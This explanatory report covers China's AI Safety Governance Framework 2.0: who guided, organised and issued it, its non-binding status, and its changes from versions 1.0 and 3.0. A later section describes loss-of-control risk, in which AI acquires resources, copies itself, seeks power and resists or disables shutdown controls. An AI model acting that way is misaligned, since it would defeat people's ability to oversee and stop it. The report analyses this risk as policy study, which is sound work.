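# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0: who drafted it, how it was released, and what it was for

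## The framework and the institutions behind it

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (人工智能安全治理框架 2.0) is an official Chinese guide to the risks of artificial intelligence. It sorts those risks into categories, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and advises the people who build, deploy and use AI systems. It was released on 15 September 2025 in the south-western city of Kunming, at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week, a yearly public campaign (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). The framework is not legally binding. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, which is also non-binding. Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026, making 2.0 the second of three versions released a year apart.

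The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the drafting of Framework 2.0, and the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT/CC) organised it. A standards committee known as TC260 counts the framework among its technical documents. English-language accounts differ on how the three organisations relate to one another, and they appear to contradict each other about TC260.

### The Cyberspace Administration of China

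The CAC is China's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and its main online censor. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a small office that the State Council (China's cabinet) created to manage online content. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces how its powers grew. In 2014 the State Council authorised it to manage online content nationally and enforce the rules governing it. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 made it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work across other regulators. Two 2021 laws, on data security and personal information, gave it more coordinating powers and authority over the transfer of data abroad.

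The CAC licenses online news services, orders apps removed from app stores and imposes fines. Its best-known fine was US$1.2 billion, against the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2022. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the US and UK AI safety institutes, explains that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to test their models and submit them to the CAC before deployment. It also says the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever stopped a model on safety grounds.

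The CAC answers to the Communist Party. In March 2018 the State Council described it as a single institution with two nameplates, the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网络安全和信息化委员会办公室), and listed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The commission is a Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, and Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* calls the CAC its executive arm. The same director heads the CAC and the Office, and DigiChina found that the Party title always comes first in official listings.

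The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the CAC are the same organisation, and Chinese announcements use both names. In Xinhua's preview of the 2.0 launch, *China to unveil new version of AI safety governance framework* (2025), the official who spoke for Cybersecurity Week came from the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The announcement a week later credited the CAC's guidance.

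Outsiders can establish that the CAC oversaw the drafting, but they have little means of learning what its "guidance" involved, including how closely it read the drafts. DigiChina points out that the CAC, unlike most Chinese regulators, publishes neither its internal structure nor its budget, and that as of August 2022 nobody had reported a meeting of the commission above it.

### TC260 and the question of who runs it

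TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, develops China's national cybersecurity standards. One of its working groups covers emerging technologies, including AI. TC260 has influence because regulators and companies use the technical requirements it writes, but it cannot fine a company or withdraw a product.

The committee used to have a different name. UNIDIR's *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, an entry in the United Nations disarmament research institute's database, uses the old name and gives a founding date of 15 April 2002. The current Chinese name changes only "information security" (信息安全) to "cybersecurity" (网络安全). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which contains an English version of the CAC's statement on 2.0, still attributes the framework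 to the committee under its old name. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards* has both names in one entry from February 2026. The number 260 refers to the same committee under both names.

The more substantial disagreement is over TC260's parent body. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe TC260 as under the CAC. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reads "National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC", and China Daily (2024) named the committee the same way when version 1.0 came out. SAC is the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, and is separate from the CAC. The State Council created SAC in 2001, and the State Administration for Market Regulation runs it.

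The cover is right about formal membership, since TC260 is one of the Chinese technical committees that the SAC organises. Official documents reflect this relationship. In February 2026, for instance, the SAC released a programme of recommended national standards, and TC260's secretariat then announced its plan for the seven that concerned cybersecurity. When a TC260 draft becomes a national standard, the market regulator and the SAC issue it, and the preface lists TC260 as the committee that proposed and administers it.

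Good evidence supports the Carnegie description of how the committee was supervised in practice. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a report from an association of American technology companies, covers the first meeting of the committee's second term, in January 2016. The CAC led the committee but shared the running of it with other agencies. A CAC vice minister served as chair, and the CAC's minister gave a keynote speech. The seven vice-chairs were officials from the CAC and other agencies, including the ministries of industry and public security and the state secrecy bureau. The secretariat was at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry.

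In August 2016 the CAC strengthened this arrangement by issuing guidelines on cybersecurity standards with the SAC and the quality inspection authority of the time. Mondaq's *China releases guidelines to strengthen cybersecurity standardisation* says they made TC260 solely responsible for reviewing, approving and releasing national cybersecurity standards. This overstates TC260's role in releasing them, since finished standards still carry the names of the market regulator and the SAC, but the guidelines did concentrate the work in one committee chaired by a CAC official. China Justice Observer's *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization (2016)* lists the issuing body under the CAC's Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and marks the guidelines as still valid.

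Stratford and Luo, lawyers who followed the committee at the time, called it "jointly supervised" by the SAC and the CAC, which is probably the best short description. The evidence on who held the chair is ten years old, and the names have surely changed, but the working relationship looks much the same. The CAC proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated content, and TC260 was given the job of producing it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) again describes TC260 as organising the work, this time on version 3.0, under the CAC's guidance. Describing TC260 as "under the CAC" is therefore fair as to who steers it, but legally wrong, because it formally belongs to the SAC.

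### CNCERT/CC

The third body is the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC). Many countries have computer emergency response teams, which gather reports of attacks and software flaws, warn the organisations at risk and help to coordinate the repair. Sheehan and Singer place CNCERT/CC, like TC260, under the CAC.

CNCERT/CC contributes expertise, while the CAC makes binding rules and decides which models may go on the market. CNCERT/CC has experience in writing AI standards. The preface to China's national standard on the safety of generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists it second among several dozen drafting organisations, after the institute that housed TC260's secretariat and ahead of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud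 and DeepSeek. The emergency response centre was already a regular participant in the Chinese standards system, which makes it a less surprising organiser for a document that also deals with employment and ethics.

### What a "technical document" is

In its statement on Framework 2.0, the CAC calls it a technical document of TC260. Such documents rank fairly low in China's hierarchy of rules.

Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest. Much of the CAC's authority rests on one of them, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. Regulations written by the CAC rank next, such as the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which it issued with other agencies. These regulations are the basis for the model testing and submission described above. Companies have to obey them, but their exact legal category is unclear because binding "departmental rules"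 are issued by State Council agencies, and the CAC, as DigiChina notes, is formally outside the State Council. The CAC also publishes opinions and notices, which rank lower and are not normally enforceable in law.

China's national standards are either mandatory, with the code GB, or recommended, with the code GB/T (the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended"). Most of TC260's standards are GB/T. The opening entries of SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), a list from a European standards office in China, include only one mandatory standard, GB 46864-2025, on wiping data from electronic products.

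The generative AI standard that CNCERT/CC helped to draft, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended, not mandatory. Under the standard, providers should not collect data from any source where more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of sampled model outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing, testing and evaluation of AI services, so a company that wants to get through the CAC's process has a strong reason to meet it. China's cybersecurity laws and regulations themselves seldom cite technical standards, the legal scholars 郗 and 柳 (2026) found, and most of the citations are to a few mandatory ones.

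Framework 2.0 is a TC260 technical document, a class that ranks below all of these. Such documents have no GB number, and neither the SAC nor the market regulator issues them. A company that disregards one does not break a law or violate a national standard by doing so.

A low-ranking document of this kind can still lead to a national standard. GB/T 45654-2025 grew out of a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. Fourteen months later the market regulator and the SAC issued the national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. But the earlier document already contained specific testing procedures, while the framework is broader. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which looked at version 1.0, found no concrete guidance in it on how to carry out the measures it recommends, so turning the framework into a standard would take more work.

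The framework could also influence companies without binding them. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about version 3.0, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law agreed that the framework is not compulsory, but compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. Wen added that firms that follow it voluntarily may earn more trust from customers. This is one academic's reading of the later version, and Wen gave no case of a regulator using the framework this way. The reading is consistent, though, with the fact that the body that guided the framework also decides on models.

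### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The framework's official purpose goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), a short diplomatic statement of positions addressed to other governments. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, in a speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum for International Cooperation, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. It creates no obligations for other governments or for Chinese companies.

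The Initiative gives development and security equal weight and holds that AI should always remain under human control. It asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and calls for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It also proposes testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk, and managing them differently by tier and category. It does not specify what the tiers should be or who should assign systems to them.

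The passages on international cooperation are the most political. Framework 2.0 calls for respecting national sovereignty and giving developing countries a larger voice, and it supports UN discussions of an international institution to govern AI. It also opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures to hold back other countries' AI.

The standards system was responsible for turning such positions into guidance for engineers and managers. TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, and DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes the framework's stated purpose as implementing the Initiative.

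## The September 2025 announcement and the drafting credits

Chinese officials announced the update a week before they released it. On 8 September 2025, Xinhua reported that China would unveil a new version of the framework during China Cybersecurity Week, from 15 to 21 September. Kunming would host the opening ceremony and the main events, including a high-level forum on cybersecurity technology and an expo of security products. Twelve smaller forums would cover subjects such as government systems, personal data and AI safety. Gao Lin, a spokesperson for the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the CAC under its Party name), also promised talent fairs and contests to connect security specialists with technology and investment. Xinhua did not name the drafters, describe the changes or give the day of the release.

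The week opened on Monday 15 September. Much of it concerned conventional cybersecurity, judging from the HKSAR Government's *Hong Kong cybersecurity industry delegation attends 2025 China Cybersecurity Week* (2025), a press release from that evening that does not mention AI. Tony Wong, Hong Kong's Commissioner for Digital Policy, attended the opening ceremony in Kunming and gave a keynote speech at a Cybersecurity Technology Summit. He spoke about protecting critical infrastructure and about security for the National Games and a legislative election, both due in Hong Kong later that year.

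Jiang reported in China Daily that Framework 2.0 was released at the week's "main forum" in Kunming. This was probably the event that Xinhua called a high-level forum and the Hong Kong government called a summit, rather than one of the twelve sub-forums, but no source says so explicitly.

The CAC published a statement on its website the same day and attached the full text of the framework in Chinese and English. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the English follows the Chinese in a single PDF. The first version also has an official English text; SESEC's reprint of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) includes a notice that the English wording comes from the committee. Foreign readers could therefore quote both editions without translating them, but many read the CAC's statement about 2.0 in other people's translations and summaries.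 Small differences in wording account for some of the disagreement over who wrote the framework.

### The CAC's account of the drafting

The CAC's statement is three short paragraphs long in Geopolitechs' English version. In the first, the CAC gave the date and occasion and wrote that Framework 2.0 "was officially released" at the main forum, without saying who released it.

The second paragraph begins with version 1.0, which the CAC ties to the Global AI Governance Initiative and says attracted wide attention at home and abroad. The CAC gives a different reason for version 2.0, citing a year of rapid progress in AI that had brought new opportunities and challenges. Read strictly, the statement presents the first version as a way of implementing the Initiative and the second as an update to the first. A year later, however, the CAC's notice on version 3.0, carried by Xinhua, said both the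 2024 and 2025 versions were meant to implement the Initiative.

The drafting credits come next, in a single sentence. The CAC describes its own part as guidance and adds no detail.

In Geopolitechs' translation, CNCERT/CC "organized" the people who produced the framework. Organizing usually means choosing participants, dividing up the work and collecting the results, but the CAC does not list CNCERT/CC's tasks.

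The CAC says that "professional AI institutions, research institutes, and industry enterprises" drafted the document jointly, but it names none of them. The English wording also leaves it unclear whether CNCERT/CC's own staff wrote any of the text or only coordinated those who did. CNCERT/CC is an emergency response centre with experience of drafting AI standards, so it could have done either.

TC260 appears only in the following sentence, where the CAC calls Framework 2.0 a technical document of the committee. The CAC does not say that TC260 organised, wrote, reviewed or approved anything. Its description places the framework within the standards system and implies that the committee issued it, but is weak evidence about who did the work. Xinhua's 2026 notice explicitly lists TC260 as the body that issued both 1.0 and 2.0.

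According to the CAC's announcement, the drafters incorporated recent developments in AI into the 2024 text, refined its risk categories and updated its countermeasures. The CAC was more cautious about risk grading, writing only that the new version was "exploring" methods.

### What the CNCERT/CC official said

The third paragraph reports the views of an unnamed CNCERT/CC official. The official said the release was in line with global trends in AI development, balanced innovation with governance, and deepened consensus on AI safety and ethics. The framework was meant to foster a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for developing AI, and to build a way of governing it across borders, sectors and industries. The official also expected it to help cooperation on AI safety "under multilateral mechanisms" and to spread the technology's benefits to all of humanity.

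These aims are broad, and most concern agreement and cooperation. The official did not explain how a company should use the framework, whether regulators would refer to it, or which standards might follow. The official also did not describe how the drafting group had worked, although CNCERT/CC had organised it.

In China Daily's report on version 1.0 a year earlier, TC260 itself described the document as technical guidance for a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem of AI research and application. In 2025 the spokesperson came from CNCERT/CC and said "controllable" instead of "fair and transparent". The new wording did not mark a lasting change in the framework's vocabulary, since version 3.0, which TC260 published in 2026, still aims at AI that is safe, reliable, fair and transparent. The change of spokesperson is more informative because it matches the drafting credits.

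### The acknowledgements

The CAC's statement describes the drafters only by type, but Framework 2.0 names organisations in its acknowledgements. Sheehan and Singer report that these include the country's most influential "government-adjacent technical organizations", along with leading research labs, universities and companies. They name two of the companies, Alibaba and Huawei, but do not reproduce the list or give its length.

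Their description fits the CAC's three categories well. The labs and universities correspond to the research institutes, the two technology groups to the industry enterprises, and the government-adjacent organisations presumably to the "professional AI institutions". Sheehan and Singer conclude that many of China's leading specialists in AI policy, evaluation and standards worked together across organisations on the framework. This supports the CAC's claim that the work was collective, and is better evidence than the press reports because it comes from the document itself.

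The acknowledgements are limited evidence about authorship. In documents of this kind, an organisation may be thanked for writing a chapter, commenting on a draft or sending someone to a meeting, and Sheehan and Singer do not say which of these the acknowledgements refer to. Alibaba and Huawei clearly contributed, but it is uncertain how much of the text either company shaped.

The acknowledgements section seems to have been new in 2025. TC260's table of contents for version 1.0 runs from the principles to the safety guidelines for general users and lists no acknowledgements. The table of contents for version 3.0 lists them in both languages, and its page numbers show that the Chinese acknowledgements fit on a single page.

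### Why other accounts name different authors

Several news reports and databases credit the framework to different bodies. Most of them relied on the CAC's statement, each repeating a different part, so they are not independent confirmation of one another.

Jiang wrote on the day of the release that CNCERT/CC and the institutions and companies had "jointly developed" the framework. That makes CNCERT/CC a co-author, which the CAC's sentence allows but does not establish. Jiang did not mention TC260, and mentioned the CAC only as the source of the news release. Two months later, in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) wrote that "China released" version 2.0, but credited TC260 with releasing version 1.0.

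In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) wrote that the Chinese government drafted the framework with professional institutions, research organisations and "leading enterprises". The CAC listed the same three groups of partners, so Lin was probably summarising the same sentence and treating the official bodies as one government. Lin also repeated much of what the CNCERT/CC official had said about the framework without attributing it, so someone who read only this article could mistake an official's hopes for a newspaper's assessment.

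The summary in MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025), which the regulatory news service published the next morning with the CAC's statement, says CNCERT/CC led the drafting. "Led" suggests more control over the content than organising the writers does. The difference may come from translation. GMT8 Press' *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released* (2025), an English rendering of the statement on a news aggregator, says the centre "led the organization of" the drafters, while Geopolitechs uses "organized". GMT8 Press' phrase could easily have become MLex's "led by". Neither version gives CNCERT/CC the final say over the text.

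Other accounts name TC260 because they start from the document's status. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* is an entry in a database that records policies as actions by official bodies, which probably explains the verb "adopted". The entry lists the framework under "cybersecurity regulation", which could mislead because the framework is not binding. SESEC also wrote that TC260 released version 2.0, citing the CAC's announcement.

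Most of these differences disappear once guiding, organising, writing and issuing are treated as separate roles, but the sources still differ on who issued Framework 2.0. Sheehan and Singer write that TC260 and CNCERT/CC both released and officially housed it. The 2026 notice credits the release to TC260 alone. A joint release is quite possible, because Sheehan and Singer had studied the document closely, and whoever wrote the notice a year later to introduce version 3.0 had little reason to mention a second issuer. TC260 was an issuer on either account, but the evidence for CNCERT/CC's role as one comes only from Sheehan and Singer.

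### The credits of the three versions

Version 1.0 had the simplest credits. China Daily reported that TC260 had "conducted research and developed" the framework, and the committee's name is the only one on the title page. Neither the newspaper nor the framework's opening pages mention guidance from the CAC, but the regulator was probably involved. Geopolitechs writes that the CAC "orchestrated" the release in September 2024, and the CAC published its own statement on version 1.0 the same day. Geopolitechs also describes TC260 as having gathered views from across the AI community, so the first version had outside contributors too, although its table of contents lists no acknowledgments page.

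Xinhua carried the version 3.0 notice from the CAC's official WeChat account. The CAC therefore announced both the second and third versions, which makes their credits easier to compare. It again said it had guided the work. This time TC260 organised it, and the CAC named two of the participants, a state research institute called the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. TC260's preface to version 3.0 gives the same account but names neither participant.

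| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | None stated | CAC | CAC |
| Organiser | TC260, as developer | CNCERT/CC | TC260 |
| Contributors | Not named | AI institutions, research institutes and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei | China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and other institutions and companies |
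| Issuer | TC260 | TC260, perhaps with CNCERT/CC | TC260 |
| Sources | China Daily, TC260 | Geopolitechs, Sheehan and Singer, Xinhua | Xinhua, TC260 |

Version 2.0 is the only edition for which the official account names an organiser other than TC260. The 2026 notice does not mention CNCERT/CC, either as a participant in version 3.0 or as the organiser of version 2.0. Neither the CAC nor TC260 explains the change.

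CNCERT/CC may still have worked on version 3.0. The Chinese wording presents the two named bodies as examples from a longer list of institutions and companies, and CNCERT/CC could easily be one of the others. It was still working with TC260 on AI in January 2026, when the committee's secretariat circulated a draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (TC260, 2026), whose main title means "practice guide to cybersecurity standards". CNCERT/CC is twelfth in the guide's list of drafting organisations and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre is thirteenth, so both were helping to write TC260 guidance on AI eight months before version 3.0 appeared.

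### Authors, division of labour and consultation

The January 2026 guide also shows how much a Chinese technical document can disclose about its origins. TC260 describes the guide as a technical document related to standards, and like the framework, it is not a formal standard. Its preface names 22 drafting organisations, including two state banks, several ministries' data centres, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi, and lists 51 people as the main drafters.

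No public account of Framework 2.0 comes close to this. The CAC named no individual authors, and neither did Jiang, Lin or Sheehan and Singer. Some of the experts who explained the framework after its release may have helped write it, but the press presents them as commentators. For example, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a commentary for the CAC's website, and Jiang quotes it without suggesting that Wang helped draft the framework.

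No one has published which contributors wrote which parts of the framework. It covers subjects as different as software flaws, weapons of mass destruction and unemployment, so the same people probably did not write all of it. Knowing who wrote each part would help readers judge the text. Alibaba, for instance, releases open models, and Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 gives much more attention to the risks of open models than version 1.0 did. It is not known whether Alibaba argued for those passages, softened them or never saw them before publication.

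It is also unclear whether anyone outside the invited group could comment on a draft. TC260 wrote in version 1.0 that the control measures would need continual updating and that all stakeholders should be invited to refine the framework. One way to do this is to publish a draft for comment, as TC260 did on its website with the January 2026 guide. The CAC did not mention a similar step for Framework 2.0. Xinhua's notice of 8 September did not invite comments either, and the release was only a week away, too late to use many of them.

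## What the text says about version 1.0 and the Global AI Governance Initiative

In the preface to Framework 2.0, the drafters explained why they had revised the document after only a year. AI had advanced "beyond expectation", and Jiang reports two of the advances. Developers had built high-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and had openly released small, efficient models, which made it much easier for other people to run their own AI systems. The drafters added that AI risks were changing quickly in form and scale, and that people's understanding of them was also changing.

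TC260 had given much the same reason in version 1.0, where it called for regular updates because rapid development was changing "the forms, impacts, and our perception of safety risks".

The point about open models was a bigger departure from version 1.0, which treated open-source release mainly as a benefit and recommended it as a way to make the AI supply chain more secure. Only one risk it listed was close to a drawback of open release, namely that security flaws in a foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) can pass to the systems built on it. Version 2.0 kept that concern and added that open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", as Sheehan and Singer quote it. Its countermeasure amounts to a call for better assessment of how flaws spread, which does little about a criminal who retrains a model on purpose.

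Geopolitechs also lists AI agents and brain-computer interfaces among the developments behind the update. Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, became central to the framework a year later. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar whom CCTV News interviewed, dates the shift towards agents to the end of 2025, after version 2.0 came out. Version 3.0 has an appendix on managing their risks.

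### How each version refers to the Initiative

TC260 wrote in the opening paragraph of version 1.0 that it had formulated the framework "to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative". It also wanted to build consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals.

Version 2.0 contains nearly the same words, but according to Sheehan and Singer, they describe version 1.0. Neither they nor Jiang, who also quotes the document at length, reports a sentence in which the drafters claim this purpose for version 2.0. In 2025, the CAC and Lin likewise tied only version 1.0 to the Initiative.

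The CAC's 2026 notice, carried by Xinhua, therefore goes further than the 2025 text by saying that version 2.0 also serves to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The two do not seriously conflict, since a revised edition of a document written to implement the Initiative can reasonably be said to serve the same purpose. But the 2025 text is better evidence of what the drafters chose to say at the time.

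The Chinese preface to version 3.0 no longer mentions the Initiative. In the preface, TC260 names the two earlier versions as the basis of its work and describes the past year's advances in AI.

### Provisions that match the Initiative

The provisions are a better test of the connection to the Initiative than the stated purpose, because a purpose is easy to state. Three provisions correspond closely to points in the Initiative.

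In version 1.0, TC260 placed the duty of human control most directly on users in key sectors, such as government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, who should make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control". Version 2.0 applies the idea more widely. Its appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a system of human control at critical stages of AI systems, so that people have the final say over decisions.

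The second match concerns risk tiers, which neither the Initiative nor version 1.0 defined. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no figure for the threshold. Version 2.0 names the levels and lists factors for assigning them.

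The third and oddest match is on trade. In version 1.0, TC260 used the Initiative's phrase "unilateral coercive measures" for export restrictions and technology barriers that could cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. It listed these restrictions among AI's *inherent* safety risks, alongside unexplainable outputs and poisoned training data, although an export ban is not a defect in an AI system. The passage makes more sense as a diplomatic position that the committee added to a technical list.

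The state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2024), in *人工智能风险治理报告* ("AI risk governance report"), summarises the Initiative's point on risk prevention as a call for AI that is safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. TC260's corresponding list in version 1.0 has transparency instead of controllability. In version 2.0 the drafters added a principle on preventing loss of control, which brought the framework closer to the Initiative on this point.

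Version 2.0 thus matches the Initiative more closely than version 1.0 did on control and tiers, even though its drafters apparently claimed less of a connection. The resemblance does not prove that they worked from the Initiative. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an expert commentary that version 2.0 responds to international consensus on ideas such as trustworthy AI, so the drafters could have taken the same ideas from several sources.

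Version 1.0, released in 2024, already mentioned the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, so version 2.0's call to work through them is less of a change than Geopolitechs suggests. In version 1.0, TC260 also supported building an international institution for AI governance within the UN framework.

### What the drafters kept and changed

SESEC found that version 2.0 keeps version 1.0's overall order of governance principles, safety risks, technical measures and safety guidelines. Both versions also have a chapter on broader governance measures, such as ethics reviews and incident reporting, between the technical measures and the guidelines.

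The two versions also share a method. In version 1.0, TC260 named and briefly described each risk, then used a table to match it with numbered technical countermeasures and with broader policies. For biased outputs, for example, it recommended using secure development standards to remove discriminatory tendencies from models. Sheehan and Singer describe the same pairing of risks and countermeasures as the core of version 2.0.

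| | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance principles | Four | A fifth added, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control |
| Main risk categories | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative |
| Individual risks | 26 | Nearly 30 |
| Grading | AI systems, with no named levels | AI risks, in five levels |
| Safety guidelines | By role: developers, service providers, users in key areas, general users | By stage: research and development, deployment, operation, use |
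| Appendix on trustworthy AI | No | Yes |
| Sources | TC260 | SESEC, Jiang, Sheehan and Singer, Geopolitechs |

The number of risks grew only slightly, and some of the passages that commentators quote from version 2.0 were already in version 1.0. Sheehan and Singer cite the recommendation to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training, a countermeasure against weapons of mass destruction. The 2024 text contains that recommendation in almost identical words. In version 2.0, the drafters added an explanation of the danger. They wrote that terrorists could exploit models because the broad datasets used for training may include basic knowledge about such weapons, and because some models can also retrieve outside documents while answering.

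The guidelines also mix old and new. Version 1.0 had 35 of them, and Geopolitechs counts more than 30 in version 2.0, so they changed mostly in arrangement and detail. TC260 had already asked developers in 2024 for the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, though Geopolitechs gives this as an example of the new guidance. Both versions also advise users not to enter sensitive information.

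Arranging the guidelines by stage helps a company that adapts a model, builds a product with it and then runs the service. Under version 1.0, such a company counted as both a developer and a service provider, so it had to combine two lists. Under version 2.0, it can follow the guidelines in the order of its own project, from research to daily use. However, this arrangement may make it less clear which company is responsible when several work on the same product.

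Grading changed more in substance. Version 1.0 would have graded the AI system, whereas version 2.0 grades the risk by application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The same model could therefore fall into different levels if a small shop used it to answer questions about opening hours and a national hospital network used it to help with diagnoses. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather high-level, and the drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it.

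### Whether version 1.0 already had derivative risks

Sources disagree about whether version 1.0 included derivative risks. Geopolitechs writes that it had three types of risk: inherent, application and derivative. SESEC counts two and treats derivative risks as an addition in 2025, as does Jiang.

The text of version 1.0 shows that it divides risks into two categories. Its chapter on risks has two parts, "AI's inherent safety risks" and "Safety risks in AI applications", and its final table uses the same headings. TC260 also wrote in the framework's principles that it identified risks from "two perspectives: the technology itself and its application".

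Geopolitechs probably attributed version 2.0's categories to version 1.0. Its examples of derivative risks include data centres' electricity use and students losing creativity by relying on AI, neither of which is in the 2024 list. It also places flaws in chips and software under application risks, whereas TC260 had put them under inherent risks.

The mistake is understandable, because some of the risks now called derivative were in version 1.0 under another name. TC260 listed three "ethical risks" in the application category: discrimination and a widening "intelligence divide", challenges to the traditional social order, and AI becoming uncontrollable. All three appear among the derivative risks in SESEC's and Jiang's accounts of version 2.0. The passage Jiang quotes on the social order repeats version 1.0's list of traditional views that AI may upset, on employment, childbirth and education.

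The new category does add substance. In 2024, version 1.0 mentioned work only in that general passage about traditional views and industries. Version 2.0, from 2025, says that AI is weakening the value of labour and markedly reducing demand for traditional workers. It also warns that disorderly construction of computing facilities is using up electricity, land and water, and that people could become emotionally dependent on AI products designed to seem human. These effects can occur when a system works as intended and nobody misuses it, so they fit poorly under technical flaws or misuse, the two sources of risk that TC260 named in version 1.0.

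### Loss of human control in both versions

The drafters changed how the framework treats loss of control but left their description of the risk almost the same. In version 1.0 it is the last of the 26 risks. TC260 warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". Elsewhere in version 1.0, the committee used "loss of control" to mean an ordinary failure in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, caused by improper use or an attack.

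The newsletter AI Safety in China highlighted the passage at the time in a headline that described the 2024 framework as "including frontier risks", meaning risks from the most advanced AI. Hong therefore gives version 2.0 a little too much credit for bringing existential risks into policy considerations.

The countermeasures in version 1.0 were much weaker than the warning. TC260's table lists only one technical measure for the risk, equipping AI systems in key sectors with efficient emergency management and control. This would not cover a laboratory training a powerful model for general use. The guidelines help somewhat, since they call for developers to use reliable alignment algorithms (methods for making a system behave as people intend) to keep "value and ethical risks" controllable, and TC260 classed loss of control as an ethical risk. They also call for users in key sectors to be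 able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. But a system trying to seize control would presumably resist being switched off, and the 2024 text does not address that possibility.

Version 2.0, in Jiang's translation, lists the same behaviours in the same order: acquiring resources, self-replication, self-awareness and seeking power. It adds a cause, a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, but says only that such a leap "cannot be excluded".

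The larger changes are in the rest of the document. Preventing loss of control becomes one of the five governing principles, and human control comes first in the appendix on trustworthy AI, which also calls for aligning AI with human values. Framework 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These are meant to stop a system that has begun to act against its operators, but it is unclear how well they would work. Sheehan and Singer quote no test for what counts as an extreme situation and no rule on who should intervene, and a stop button is only useful if the system cannot disable it or copy itself elsewhere first.

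TC260 kept both the principle and the appendix in version 3.0. The committee had previously treated rapid self-improvement as a future possibility, but in the 2026 preface it writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself in a self-accelerating way, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of that progress will escape their control.

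## How analysts read the framework and what officials did next

Framework 2.0 can be read in two main ways, as part of China's AI diplomacy or as a plan for domestic standards and rules. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think about AI risks, and to give early notice of new standards, if its main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and AI developers. A diplomatic text might include a risk mainly because other governments care about it.

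### Evidence for the diplomatic reading

The most direct evidence is the preface's reference to the Global AI Governance Initiative, although the drafters apparently tied only version 1.0 to the initiative. Promoting consensus among governments is an unusual task for a national cybersecurity committee.

Sheehan and Singer also point to the official English text that accompanied both versions. This is weaker evidence, because an English text is useful for domestic regulation too. Foreign companies that sell AI products in China need to know what its regulators expect, and TC260 opened its work to foreign participation in 2016.

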